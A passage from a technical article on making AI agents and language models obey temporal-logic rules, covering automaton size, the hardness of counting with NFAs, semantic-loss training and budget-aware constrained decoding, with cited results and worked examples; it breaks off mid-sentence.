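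The worst case is uncommon in practice. In *Compositional Approach to Translate LTLf/LDLf into Deterministic Finite Automata*, De Giacomo and Favorito (2021) present a tool that builds DFAs for the smallest parts of a formula and combines them step by step, merging equivalent states as it goes. The method's theoretical bound is a tower of exponentials of no fixed height, which is worse than the standard method's bound. In their tests, however, the tool was competitive with existing ones, mainly because merging keeps the intermediate automata small. *Linear Temporal Logic – From Infinite to Finite Horizon* attributes the doubly exponential bound for generating whole programs from LTL formulas mostly to how much a short formula can express.

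Writing a rule in terms of past events can sometimes avoid one of the exponentials. Pure-past LTL describes a trace by looking backwards from its end, and *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) gives a single-exponential upper bound on the size of the resulting DFAs. Rule A becomes "every *read* so far came after an *auth*", and Rule B becomes "no *read* has happened since the last *log*, or none has happened at all".

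### Many rules at once

An agent usually has to obey several rules. The DFA for all of them runs the separate DFAs side by side, with one state for each combination of their states. Ten rules with four states each can therefore need 4^10 = 1,048,576 states. Unrolling that DFA over 100 steps with four kinds of event would produce a circuit with about 420 million AND gates.

Merging equivalent states often helps, as it did for Rules A and B, but it cannot help if the rules concern separate matters. Suppose an agent uses ten databases, each with its own access log, and Rule B applies to each of them. The DFA has to record which of the ten logs are due. Each possible set of due logs needs its own state, because for any two sets, some series of log entries completes one but not the other. Ten databases therefore require 2^10 = 1,024 states, and twenty require more than a million. Darwiche and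 Marquis found a general version of this problem. On standard assumptions, none of the circuit forms they accept as compilation targets lets a program join any number of circuits with AND in polynomial time.

An NFA can be far smaller if it accepts the violations, which are the traces where at least one of the ten logs is missing at the end. It has a starting state, where it can remain on any event, and one accepting state for each database. On a *read* of database 7, for instance, it may move to state 7. It then stays there on every event except a *log* for database 7, for which it has no transition. This NFA has 11 states, while the smallest DFA for the same traces has 1,024.

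Sun and Meel list ten families of conditions with a similar gap. Most ask whether some keyword from a list appears in a certain pattern. In these five examples, k is a distance or a count and w is the number of keywords:

| Condition | NFA states grow like | Smallest DFA's states grow like |
|---|---|---|
| The k-th token from the end is a keyword | k | 2^k |
| Some keyword repeats k tokens apart | k × w | w^k |
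| Some keyword appears at least k times | k × w | k^w |
| Some keyword appears exactly once | w | 3^w |
| Some keyword appears on both sides of a separator | w | 2^w |

In the other five families, the NFA grows like w and the DFA like 2^w or 3^w. In the "exactly once" family, for example, the DFA grows this fast because it has to record whether each keyword has appeared never, once or more than once. With 20 keywords, the most Sun and Meel used, there are about 3.5 billion combinations.

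Sun and Meel also ran Ctrl-G, a decoder that needs a DFA, on 500 tasks whose NFAs had at most 50 states. Even with the smallest possible DFAs, Ctrl-G produced a valid output within 256 seconds on only 226 tasks with one language model and 217 with another. They picked these families because they are hard for DFAs, so the results do not show how often ordinary rules cause trouble.

Dang and colleagues give a more practical example, the grammar of SQL, the standard database query language. Over characters, their NFA had 7,999 states and the equivalent DFA had 57,263. Over tokens, the NFA had 31,858 states, and they ran out of memory building the DFA. The sevenfold increase over characters is far below the exponential worst case, but a DFA can become unusable long before it reaches that size.

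They also describe a plausible format for tool calls that has optional fields x1 to xn and y1 to yn and requires at least one matching pair, such as x3 and y3. The NFA for this format grows in proportion to n, while the smallest DFA grows exponentially.

### Why an exact count is hard with an NFA

A program can unroll an NFA in the same way as a DFA. The resulting circuit is decomposable and smooth, but it may not be deterministic, because one trace can follow several accepting paths. Evaluating the circuit with sums and products then counts that trace several times.

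This happens even with a single database. The NFA for "a *log* is missing at the end" has two states. With the running example's event probabilities, its circuit gives 0.72 after two events, but the true probability is 0.56. The difference of 0.16 is the probability of the trace *read, read*, which the NFA accepts along two paths, one for each *read*. After four events the circuit gives 1.18, which is too large to be a probability.

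Double counting is harmless when we only need to know whether a valid ending exists. In Darwiche and Marquis's comparison, decomposability alone is enough to test whether a formula has any solution, but every form that supports counting in polynomial time is also deterministic. A budget-aware mask depends only on whether a valid ending exists, so a program can compute it directly from the NFA, as Dang and colleagues do for SQL. Computing p(rule), however, requires counting each trace exactly once.

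Counting the strings of length n that an NFA accepts, a problem known as #NFA, is #P-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that a program can check quickly. A polynomial-time algorithm for #NFA would make all such problems solvable in polynomial time, and researchers generally don't expect one to exist.

The proof in *Sampling Markov Models under Constraints* (2017) starts from 2SAT formulas, which consist of clauses such as "A or B", all of which must hold. Finding one solution of a 2SAT formula is easy, but counting the solutions is #P-complete. For each clause of a formula with n variables, the proof builds a chain of n states that accepts exactly the assignments that break the clause. All chains share one starting state, so a formula with K clauses has an NFA of Kn + 1 states. An assignment breaks the formula if and only if at least one chain accepts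 it, so subtracting the number of accepted strings from 2^n gives the number of solutions.

For the formula "(A or B) and (B or C)", we can write each assignment as three digits for A, B and C, with 0 for false. Each clause's chain accepts the assignments that make the clause false, so the chain for "A or B" accepts 000 and 001, and the chain for "B or C" accepts 000 and 100. There are four accepting paths but only three different strings, so the formula has 8 − 3 = 5 solutions. Subtracting the number of paths instead would give 8 − 4 = 4. In a large formula, the chains overlap in so many ways that correcting for the overlaps is the hard part.

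Exact counting remains easy if the NFA is unambiguous, meaning it has only one accepting path for each accepted string. *Efficient Logspace Classes for Enumeration, Counting, and Uniform Generation* (Arenas, Croquevielle and colleagues, 2019) proves this for a broader class of problems. So a rule with an unambiguous NFA does not strictly need a DFA.

### What a randomised approximation offers

Arenas and colleagues found the first fully polynomial-time randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS) for general NFAs. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the true count, and the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Because the error is relative, the scheme also works for rare events. If one string in a billion satisfies the condition, a random sample would almost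 never contain one, but an FPRAS can still estimate the count to within 10%.

The algorithm goes through the unrolled NFA one layer at a time. For every state, it keeps an estimate of how many strings lead there and a random sample of those strings. A string may reach the next state through several predecessors, so the problem is again to avoid counting it twice. *Towards practical FPRAS for #NFA* (Meel and de Colnet, 2025) puts the states in a fixed order and keeps a sampled string only if it comes through the first predecessor that accepts it. Checking whether a state accepts a given string is fast, even though counting all the strings it accepts is not.

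The first scheme was far too slow to use. Apart from factors for accuracy and confidence, its running time grew like n^17 × m^17 for an NFA with m states. At n = 100 and m = 50, that is about 10^63. The method of Meel and de Colnet grows like n² × m³, apart from the same factors and a logarithm, which is 1.25 billion at the same sizes. It is faster because it reuses the samples from one layer in the next. Earlier methods had avoided this because it makes the samples dependent, so Meel and de Colnet had to bound the effect of that dependence. Sun and Meel have since extended the method from counts to probabilities in their NFA-LM decoder.

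A good estimate of how many strings violate a rule does not always give a good estimate of how many comply. *From Alternation to FPRAS* (2025) notes that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of solutions of a 2SAT formula unless RP = NP, which would give fast randomised algorithms for many problems believed to be intractable. Yet an FPRAS can estimate the number of strings that violate the formula, because they are exactly the strings that the NFA in the proof accepts.

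Subtracting the estimated probability of a violation from one gives the probability of compliance with the same absolute error. If half of all runs obey a list of rules, a 1% error in the probability of a violation causes a 1% error in the probability of compliance. If only one run in a million obeys them, the same 1% error is ten thousand times larger than the probability of compliance. A small NFA for "at least one rule fails" therefore gives a useful estimate of p(rule) when compliance is common, but not when it is very rare.

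### When the model itself is the obstacle

So far, the events have been independent, and the difficulty has come from the rule. Language models add a separate difficulty because each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, point out that under such an autoregressive model, even the probability of a single literal is #P-hard to compute (at least as hard as the #P-complete problems). A literal is a single variable or its negation, such as "the 51st token is a 1", and its circuit has only one leaf.

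A constructed example shows why. A network generates 50 random bits, then a final bit that is almost certainly 1 if the first 50 satisfy some fixed formula and almost certainly 0 otherwise. Each step takes little computation, as does finding the probability of any complete output. But the probability that the final bit is 1 is almost exactly the number of solutions of the formula divided by 2^50. An efficient method for finding that probability in every such network would also count solutions efficiently.

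In the table above, the traces *auth, other* and *other, auth* both lead to q1. With independent events, their futures have the same probabilities, so the program can merge them and use one number for q1. A language model might give *read* a probability of 0.4 after one of these histories and 0.6 after the other. The automaton still has four states, but the probability of obeying the rule from q1 now depends on which history led there, so the program can no longer merge the two traces. In the worst case, it has to treat every history separately.

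Ahmed and colleagues distinguish the hardness of the constraint from the hardness of the distribution. A smaller automaton reduces only the hardness of the constraint, and a simpler model of the text reduces only that of the distribution. The semantic loss and NFA-LM both rely on a distribution simpler than the language model's own. NFA-LM uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model with a limited number of internal states. Sun and Meel's error bound covers the counting under that simpler model, but not the difference between the simpler model and the language model.

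The hardness result concerns the worst case, so computing p(rule) may still be tractable for some trained models and rules. If the rule holds fairly often, a developer can estimate p(rule) by running the model many times. For example, if p(rule) is 0.24, 10,000 independent runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. But if p(rule) is one in a million, there is about a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 runs will obey the rule.

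## Training a model towards the rule with the semantic loss

A circuit that computes p(rule) can also compute how much p(rule) changes when each event's probability changes slightly. One pass back down the circuit gives all these derivatives. Neural networks are trained using such derivatives, so a developer can add the rule to the training objective and train the model to increase p(rule).

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the semantic loss to train networks towards a rule. The networks output a separate probability for each of several yes-or-no variables. The loss is −ln p(rule), where p(rule) is the probability that the variables satisfy the rule, calculated as if they were independent.

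In the running example, three independent events obey Rules A and B with probability p(rule) = 0.24, so the loss is −ln 0.24 = 1.43. If a training step moves 0.1 of the first event's probability from *read* to *auth*, p(rule) rises to 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.284, and the loss falls to 1.26.

Developers multiply the semantic loss by a weight that they tune, then add it to the ordinary training loss. Computing the semantic loss requires the rule but not the correct answer, so it also works on unlabelled data. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, with the rule that each image belongs to exactly one of ten classes. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%, because the rule pushed the network to predict a single class with high confidence on the unlabelled images too.

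### Why this formula

Xu and colleagues derived the formula from a list of axioms and proved that no other formula satisfies them all, apart from a constant factor. The most important axioms are:

- Monotonicity: a stricter rule never has a smaller loss. Rule A alone holds with probability 0.444 in the running example, which gives a loss of 0.81, and adding Rule B raises the loss to 1.43.
- Correspondence with labels: if the rule only fixes the value of one variable, the loss is the ordinary loss for a labelled example (the cross-entropy).
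- Additivity: if two rules concern separate variables, their losses add up.

Monotonicity implies that the loss does not depend on how the formula is written. Two equivalent formulas imply each other, so neither can have a larger loss.

Losses based on fuzzy logic can score formulas differently even when they mean the same thing. Fuzzy logic gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces the connectives with arithmetic. In the version that Xu and colleagues compared, if A and B have degrees a and b, "A AND B" has degree max(0, a + b − 1) and "A OR B" has degree min(1, a + b). If A has degree 0.6, then "A" scores 0.6, "A AND A" scores 0.2 and "A OR A" scores 1, although all three are equivalent. The formula "at least one of three classes, and no two together" gets a perfect score when each class has degree 1/3, so it gives no training signal to a network that rates all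 three equally. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy encodings of "exactly one class" on the digits. One always scored 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of it, so neither gave a usable training signal. An advantage of fuzzy losses is that a program can evaluate the formula as written, without compiling it into a circuit.

### The first results

Xu and colleagues also tested the loss on outputs with more structure. In one task, a network had to find the shortest path through a 4-by-4 grid with a third of its connections missing. In another, a second network received a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and had to predict the same person's ranking of four others. This network had 16 yes-or-no outputs, one for each pairing of an item with a position, and only 24 of the 65,536 possible combinations are valid rankings.

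| Task | Valid | Entirely correct | Single outputs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, without semantic loss | 6.99% | 5.62% | 85.91% |
| Paths, with semantic loss | 69.89% | 28.51% | 83.14% |
| Rankings, without semantic loss | 2.72% | 1.01% | 75.78% |
| Rankings, with semantic loss | 55.28% | 13.59% | 72.43% |

The share of valid outputs rose tenfold for paths and twentyfold for rankings, but 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings were still invalid after training. The experiments deliberately used small networks and hard output spaces, so the figures illustrate the effect of the loss better than they predict a modern network's results.

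### A local approximation for sequence models

The semantic loss is cheap to compute because the outputs are independent. For a language model, p(rule) is intractable in general, so the pseudo-semantic loss of Ahmed and colleagues replaces the model's distribution with a simpler one around a sample:

1. Draw a complete output from the model.
2. At each position, swap in every possible token while keeping the rest of the output fixed, and have the model compute the probability of each altered output.
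3. Rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1 at each position.
4. Treat the positions as independent, and run the resulting probabilities through the rule's circuit.

Suppose the customer-service agent has authenticated the customer and has two events left. Its possible traces are *read, log* (probability 0.05), *other, other* (0.50) and *read, other* (0.45), so p(rule) is 0.55. Suppose the sample is *read, other*. With *other* fixed in second place, the first event is *read* with probability 0.45 / 0.95 = 0.47 and *other* with probability 0.53. With *read* fixed in first place, the second event is *log* with probability 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1. The approximation treats the two positions as independent, so it estimates p(rule) as 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.1, or about 0.57. Part of this comes from the trace *other, log*, which the agent never produces. Averaged over all three possible samples,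 weighted by their probabilities, the estimate is 0.53, close to the true 0.55.

The circuit's calculation is exact for the local distribution, but there is no bound on how far the result is from the model's true p(rule). Ahmed and colleagues tested the approximation on GPT-2. The local distribution had an average entropy of 35.08 bits, compared with 80.89 bits for GPT-2 itself, so it covers a much narrower range of texts. Its average divergence from GPT-2 near the sample was 4.8 bits, where zero would mean that the two distributions were identical. This divergence is averaged over the texts that the local distribution favours, so it barely reflects the many texts left out, and the loss does not penalise violations far from every sample.

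The second step also takes a lot of computation. A text of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has a million altered versions, and a direct implementation has to evaluate them all for each sample.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the loss on Sudoku puzzles with ten empty cells and on finding the route with the lowest total weight across maps from the video game *Warcraft II*. On Sudoku, a recurrent network, which fills in one cell after another, solved 22.4% of the puzzles without the loss and 28.2% with it. On the maps, a network that predicted the route step by step produced 76.6% valid routes without the loss and 79.0% with it, and its share of lowest-weight routes rose from 62% to 66%. A network that predicted all parts of the route independently produced 56.9% valid routes, or 61.2% with the ordinary semantic loss. Predicting step by step increased the share of valid routes far more than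 either loss did.

### Turning the automaton into a network layer

For temporal rules, a program can skip the general circuit and build the automaton into the network as a layer. In the DeepDFA method of Umili and colleagues, each event has a matrix with a row and a column for every state. An entry is 1 if the event leads from the row's state to the column's state, and 0 otherwise. The layer keeps a list of probabilities, one for each state the automaton could be in. To process an uncertain event, it multiplies this list by every event's matrix and averages the results, weighted by the events' probabilities. For the running example, this gives the same state probabilities as the unrolled circuit, ending with 0.24 in the accepting states after three steps. Every operation is a sum or a product, so derivatives pass through the layer to the network that supplied the event probabilities.

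Umili and colleagues mainly use the layer to learn a labelling function. They know the rule but not which images correspond to which events, and training adjusts the image classifier until the automaton's outputs match the labels. In one test, they classified surveillance videos of two people as showing a meeting, people moving together or neither. A three-state automaton described how these situations arise from simpler events such as walking or standing close together. DeepDFA and an earlier automaton-based method, NeSyA, both reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, with a maximum of 1) of 0.85, while the best network without the rule reached 0.78. The test used only eight training videos and three test videos, and DeepDFA's score dropped to 0.73 or 0.53 with other learning rates.

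These scores measure recognition, not obedience to a rule. Even a known rule does not always determine the labels. For example, Umili and colleagues describe a robot that has to visit a pickaxe, a lava cell and a door in any order and is rewarded only at the end. A successful run shows that the last cell was one of the three, but not which one. Rewarding each step of progress makes the labels easier to learn, but still does not distinguish all the automaton's states.

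### Losses for whole traces

*Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (Mezini, Umili and colleagues, 2025) applies the same layer to models that generate event sequences, to predict how a business process will continue from the events so far. It first adds an end symbol to the automaton, which works like the agent's *done* action. The end symbol leads from an accepting state to a permanent success state, and from any other state to a dead state.

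They propose two losses. The local loss follows a recorded trace and, at each step, adds up the probability that the model assigns to events leading to a dead state. It then takes the negative logarithm of the remaining probability and averages over the steps. Their worked example has the same form as Rule B. In a trace of five steps, including the end symbol, the response is still due at two steps, where the model assigns the end symbol probabilities of 0.15 and 0.20. The loss is (−ln 0.85 − ln 0.80) / 5 = 0.077. The local loss is quick to compute, but training uses only correct histories, and the model does not learn to recover from its own mistakes. The loss also does not penalise a model for putting off the response until it runs out of steps.

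The global loss estimates p(rule) from several complete continuations generated by the model. Choosing one definite event at each step would block the derivatives, so Mezini and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the model's scores and returns a list of probabilities with most of the weight on one event. The automaton layer then computes the probability that each continuation obeys the rule. In their example, these probabilities are 0.17, 0.80 and 0.02 for three continuations, which gives a mean of 0.33 and a loss of 1.11. The global loss works for every LTLf rule and trains the model on its own output, but its derivatives are noisier and each update requires generating whole traces.

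The experiments used three real event logs, covering sepsis cases, IT problem reports and travel permits, each with 547 to 1,665 training traces. The rules' automata had 6 to 13 states. Mezini and colleagues replaced up to 40% of the training events with random ones to test whether the rules helped the model ignore the errors. The table gives results for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, at the highest noise level. Similarity measures how closely the predicted traces match the real ones.

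| Log | Measure | No rule loss | Local loss | Global loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Obeys the rules | 63.2% | 98.9% | 95.1% |
| Sepsis | Similarity | 68.3% | 68.7% | 70.8% |
| IT problems | Obeys the rules | 91.6% | 98.6% | 100% |
| IT problems | Similarity | 91.5% | 92.9% | 86.4% |
| Travel permits | Obeys the rules | 85.4% | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| Travel permits | Similarity | 85.1% | 85.8% | 85.9% |

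These rates are much higher than those for grid paths or Sudoku, but the set-up favours the rules. Mezini and colleagues extracted them from the test traces, keeping patterns that held in at least 85% of cases, and then removed every trace that broke one. The rules therefore hold throughout the test data, which may not be true of rules that a manager writes by hand. With only 10% noise, the transformer obeyed the rules more than 99% of the time on two of the three logs even without a rule loss.

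Too much weight on the rule can also make the predictions worse. On the sepsis log with 10% noise, an LSTM, an older type of network, obeyed the rules in 100% of cases when the global loss had 95% of the total weight. But its traces' similarity to those of the hospital's real patients fell to 52.2%, compared with 73.9% without the rule loss.

Both losses shortened training for the LSTM, from between 1,327 and 1,999 passes through the data to fewer than 900. The reduction was mostly small for the transformer. Each pass with the global loss takes more computation because of the generated traces, so fewer passes do not necessarily mean less computing time.

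Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), carry the global loss over to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded runs, without trying anything out themselves. Their agents move through a grid with bombs, walls and goals. One rule forbids bombs, G(¬*bomb*), and a stricter one also requires reaching a goal, G(¬*bomb*) ∧ F *goal*. The two kinds of agent they trained gave very different results:

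| Agent | Rule | Obeys, without rule loss | Obeys, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | no bombs | 0% | 100% |
| Decision Transformer | no bombs, reach a goal | 0% | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer | no bombs | 35.3% | 49.9% |
| Trajectory Transformer | no bombs, reach a goal | 1.8% | 4.7% |

The perfect scores come from two or three training runs, and results for the stricter rule were unstable at intermediate weights. Under the first rule, the Decision Transformer at its best setting avoided all bombs but reached a goal only half the time, and its average reward was slightly lower than without the rule loss. Under the stricter rule, the Trajectory Transformer still hit a bomb in 65% of runs, about as often as before. Ansarifard and colleagues do not explain why the two agents differed.

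The Decision Transformer predicts only actions, but the automaton needs their results as input. Ansarifard and colleagues therefore had to train a second network to predict how the environment responds. If that network is wrong, training could reward a route that is safe only in the prediction.

### Does the loss favour some valid outputs over others?

A semantic loss may change the relative probabilities of the valid outputs even when it eliminates violations. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) traces one such bias to the assumption that outputs are independent.

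Their example is a traffic light that cannot be red and green at once. If the network predicts the two lights independently, the probability of a violation is p(red) × p(green). This is zero only if one of the lights is never on, so training must lead to that outcome. The network cannot represent a light that is red half the time and green the other half, although the rule permits this. A temporal rule causes the same problem. Suppose an agent should produce *read, log* half the time and *other, other* the other half. If it chooses the two events independently, a quarter of its runs will be *read, other*, which breaks Rule B. It can avoid this only by never reading or by always logging.

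Van Krieken and colleagues prove that this holds generally. An independent distribution obeys a rule with certainty only if it fixes the values of some variables and those values alone make the rule true. They also show that the distributions with zero loss often form disconnected sets, so training may have to pass through distributions with higher loss to get from one set to another.

A developer can condition the independent distribution on the rule after training. If red and green each have probability 0.5, conditioning gives each of the three valid states a probability of one third. But Van Krieken and colleagues argue that this does not help if the semantic loss has already driven the network to a solution where one light is always off.

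Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) argue in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that the bias comes instead from a truncated loss that uses only examples where the rule holds. Their version also uses examples labelled as violations, for which the loss is −ln(1 − p(rule)). They represented each light by a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1, trained one network per light on both kinds of example, and did not observe the bias.

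In the same task they found a bias in a network that does not assume independence, which used softmax to give a probability to each of the four combinations of lights. As training went on, one valid combination took most of the probability for every valid input, whatever the pictures showed. The cause is a "winner-take-all" effect, which Zombori and colleagues had already proved for a simple one-layer network. Suppose two valid outputs have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and invalid outputs share the remaining 0.5. If training adjusts the softmax scores directly, the semantic loss raises the first output's score 1.5 times as fast as the second's, so the gap widens. Conditioning on the rule would instead give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which keeps the ratio of three to two. Van Krieken and colleagues likewise found in their own simulations that a network without the independence assumption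 could represent uncertainty but tended towards near-certain solutions.

In the experiment by Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires, each picture shows whether its light is on, so a well-trained network has little uncertainty to express. Van Krieken and colleagues instead consider inputs that leave several valid answers open, as is usual when a language model writes text. Labelled violations are also unlikely to help with enforcement, because if every output has to obey the rule, a violation is never the right answer and only the truncated loss remains. The critique of independence therefore applies to enforcement with independent outputs. It does not apply directly to models that generate one event after another, but the winner-take-all effect might. In either case, minimising a semantic loss is not a way to obtain p(x | rule). The ordinary training loss can pull the model back towards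 the data, but how far depends on the weights.

### Building the rule into the output layer

A semantic probabilistic layer uses the circuit as part of the model instead of as a penalty. The network computes probabilities for the parts of the output, and the layer conditions the resulting distribution on the rule. It gives every trace that breaks the rule probability zero and divides the probabilities of the rest by p(rule), which the circuit computes. In the running example, p(rule) is 0.24, so the probability of the trace *auth, read, log* rises from 0.024 to 0.10, and the 27 traces without a *read* share the other 0.90.

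This does guarantee the rule, even before any training, as long as p(rule) is not zero. Training can then use the ordinary loss on correct outputs. It no longer needs to push the network towards certainty to avoid violations, because the layer already removes them. In the traffic-light example, probabilities of 0.5 for each light become one third for each valid state.

The layer needs a circuit of manageable size, and Ahmed and colleagues note that such layers may struggle with harder rules. It also needs a simple distribution over complete outputs, either one that treats the parts of the output as independent or a mixture of several such distributions. A mixture can express more, but van Krieken and colleagues prove that the number of components needed to cover all valid options can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

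Large language models do not meet the second requirement. The layer would need their p(rule), which is intractable to compute and was also the obstacle to using the semantic loss. A developer could have the network predict all tokens of an answer independently, but the answer would then no longer be coherent. Applying the layer to one token at a time is easy, but this makes it an ordinary step-by-step mask, which does not in general produce p(x | rule).

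## Masking the tokens that would break the rule

A mask leaves the model unchanged and intervenes only in the choice of the next token. The decoder runs the rule's automaton alongside the model and repeats five steps for every token:

1. The model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary.
2. The decoder looks up which tokens the rule permits in the automaton's current state.
3. The decoder sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity.
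4. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the decoder draws a token.
5. The automaton moves to the state that this token leads to.

Blocked tokens therefore get probability zero, and softmax divides the probabilities of the remaining tokens by their sum. In the running example, blocking *read* before authentication leaves a total probability of 0.6, so *auth* rises from 0.3 to 0.50, *log* from 0.2 to 0.33, and *other* from 0.1 to 0.17.

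Most systems share this loop but differ in how they find the tokens to block in a vocabulary of 100,000 or more, and in whether they account for the budget.

### Matching the automaton to the model's tokens

A rule refers to events, words or characters, but the model's tokens often don't line up with any of these. In the call foo(x="bar"), for instance, a single token may contain the variable name, the equals sign and the opening quotation mark. Forcing the model to use only tokens that line up with the syntax can make its output worse.

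Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, solve the problem with a transducer, an automaton that produces output as it reads. Theirs reads tokens and writes characters. For each token in the vocabulary, it has a path that starts at a central state, spells out the token and returns. They feed the transducer's output into the rule's character automaton and merge the two into a single automaton that reads tokens directly. This automaton accepts a sequence of tokens exactly when the text they spell obeys the rule. The transducer depends only on the vocabulary, so a developer can build it once per model and combine it with any number of rules.

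In a small example, the vocabulary is "f", "oo", "foo", "for" and "food", and the text must consist of one or more copies of "foo" and then a single "d". At the start, the merged automaton permits "f", "foo" and "food". It blocks "oo" because the text must start with "f", and "for" because the text can't contain an "r". After "f" it permits only "oo". The model can write "foofood" as either "foo" + "food" or "f" + "oo" + "food".

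The search for dead states has to come after the merging. If the vocabulary lacked the token "oo", "f" would still be a valid prefix at the character level, but no sequence of tokens could complete it.

Free text causes a different difficulty because a tool call's argument may allow almost any character, so the merged automaton needs a transition for almost every token in the vocabulary. Koo and colleagues replace these with a single transition that carries a precomputed list of permitted tokens. If a token fits both this transition and an ordinary one, their decoder follows the ordinary one. Ignoring the other transition can exclude some valid texts, but it cannot admit an invalid one, because both transitions belong to the rule's automaton.

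They also give a compact way to require that an argument be copied from a given passage, such as the user's message. In the customer-service case, this would stop the agent from inventing an identifier, but not from passing on a stolen one.

Finite automata cannot match brackets nested to an arbitrary depth, as JSON and most programming languages require. For such formats, Koo and colleagues use push-down automata, which add a stack that records the open brackets. Their method works only if the automaton is deterministic. If a grammar does not meet this condition, the system reports an error and the developer has to rewrite the grammar.

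Outlines and XGrammar are open-source tools for constrained decoding. Outlines translates regular expressions into DFAs, while XGrammar uses context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures. Koo and colleagues report that their system compiles rules about 7,000 times faster than the 2023 method behind Outlines. Compilation speed matters most when each request has a new rule, for example because each user's agent has different tools. According to Dang and colleagues, both Outlines and XGrammar use a prefix mask, so neither guarantees a valid output within a given budget.

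### What a prefix mask leaves unfinished

A prefix mask blocks a token only if no valid completion of any length could follow. Under Rules A and B, the only event it ever blocks is a *read* in q0. The table shows the state probabilities when the agent runs with this mask for three events:

| After step | q0 (not authenticated) | q1 (nothing due) | q2 (*log* due) | q3 (dead) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
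| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.495 | 0.38 | 0 |

The mask eliminates unauthenticated reads, which occurred in 55.6% of runs without it. But with a budget of three events, 38% of runs end in q2 with an unlogged *read*, compared with 20.4% without the mask. Runs that would have ended in the dead state now authenticate the customer, and many of them then read the record too late to log it.

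### Counting the remaining budget

Dang and colleagues' budget-aware mask permits a token only if a valid completion still fits within the budget of n tokens. It combines two calculations, one working backwards from the end of the budget and the other forwards from the text so far.

The backward calculation finds the states from which a run can still finish in time. Let β_t(s) be 1 if a run that is in state s after t tokens can be in an accepting state after n tokens, and 0 otherwise. Then:

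- β_n(s) = 1 if s is an accepting state;
- β_{t−1}(s) = 1 if at least one token leads from s to a state s′ with β_t(s′) = 1.

These values depend only on the rule and the budget, so the program can compute them all before the model generates any text. Dang and colleagues pad shorter outputs to length n, which lets a run finish early.

The forward calculation finds which states the automaton could reach after each candidate token. Let α_t(s, v) be 1 if the text so far, followed by token v, can bring the automaton to state s. The program computes α_t by following every transition that allows v from the states the text has already reached. Once the decoder chooses a token, the next step starts from the states where α_t is 1 for that token.

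The decoder permits token v at step t if some state s has both α_t(s, v) = 1 and β_t(s) = 1. Dang and colleagues store the automaton as three matrices of zeros and ones, which record the edges leaving each state, the edges entering it, and the tokens on each edge. A GPU can then check the whole vocabulary at once with a few matrix operations.

For Rules A and B and a budget of three events, β_3 is 1 for q0 and q1. At earlier steps, β is 1 for q0, q1 and q2, because one *log* leads from q2 to q1. The mask therefore blocks the same events as the prefix mask during the first two steps, and the state probabilities after step 2 are again 0.25, 0.55 and 0.20. At the third step, the mask also blocks *read* in q1 and everything except *log* in q2. The probability of ending in q1 becomes 0.125 + 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.875, and the probability of ending in q2 falls from 0.38 to 0.

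Dang and colleagues compared the two masks on 1,000 function-calling tasks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and a budget of 128 tokens. Both masks ran inside a sampler that writes several partial outputs, known as particles, side by side and regularly replaces unpromising ones with copies of better ones. The table shows how many outputs satisfied the required format:

| Format | Particles | Prefix mask | Budget-aware mask |
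|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4 | 95.3% | 100% |
| JSON | 16 | 95.4% | 100% |
| Python-like | 4 | 98.1% | 100% |
| Python-like | 16 | 99.2% | 100% |

A prefix mask can fail only when the budget runs out before the output is complete, which happened in roughly one JSON call in twenty. Using four times as many particles hardly changed that rate.

The guarantee added little decoding time. Normal decoding took 1.69 milliseconds per token. Decoding took 1.08 times as long with the prefix mask and 1.10 times as long with the budget-aware mask. The difference between the two masks is within the variation between runs.

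A developer could also reduce incomplete calls by raising the token limit, but this wouldn't guarantee that every call finishes. A call that finishes within the limit may still be wrong. If few tokens remain, the mask may force the model to close the quotation marks after half an address. The resulting call passes every format check, so the error is harder to notice than an incomplete call. When Dang and colleagues had the model write database queries, the budget-aware mask raised the share of correct results from 65.4% to 66.8% with four particles, but lowered it from 59.8% to 59.0% with one. With 500 test questions, differences this small could be due to chance.

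### Searching for a likely valid text

Collura and colleagues combine a budget-aware mask with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by every possible token and retains the highest-scoring results. They first called their method TRIDENT and later renamed it ABS.

TRIDENT first computes each automaton state's distance to acceptance in tokens. If a text has to contain both "cat" (one token) and "politician" (three tokens) before the end token, the distance is 5 at the start, 4 once "cat" is in the text, and 2 if "politician" is there but "cat" is not. The search discards every continuation whose distance is larger than the number of tokens left.

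With this pruning alone, the model could put off the required words until the last moment, and the search would then have to force them into an unsuitable sentence. TRIDENT therefore favours tokens that bring the text closer to acceptance, and does so more strongly as the budget runs out. If d is the current distance and r the number of tokens left, the strength of this pressure is

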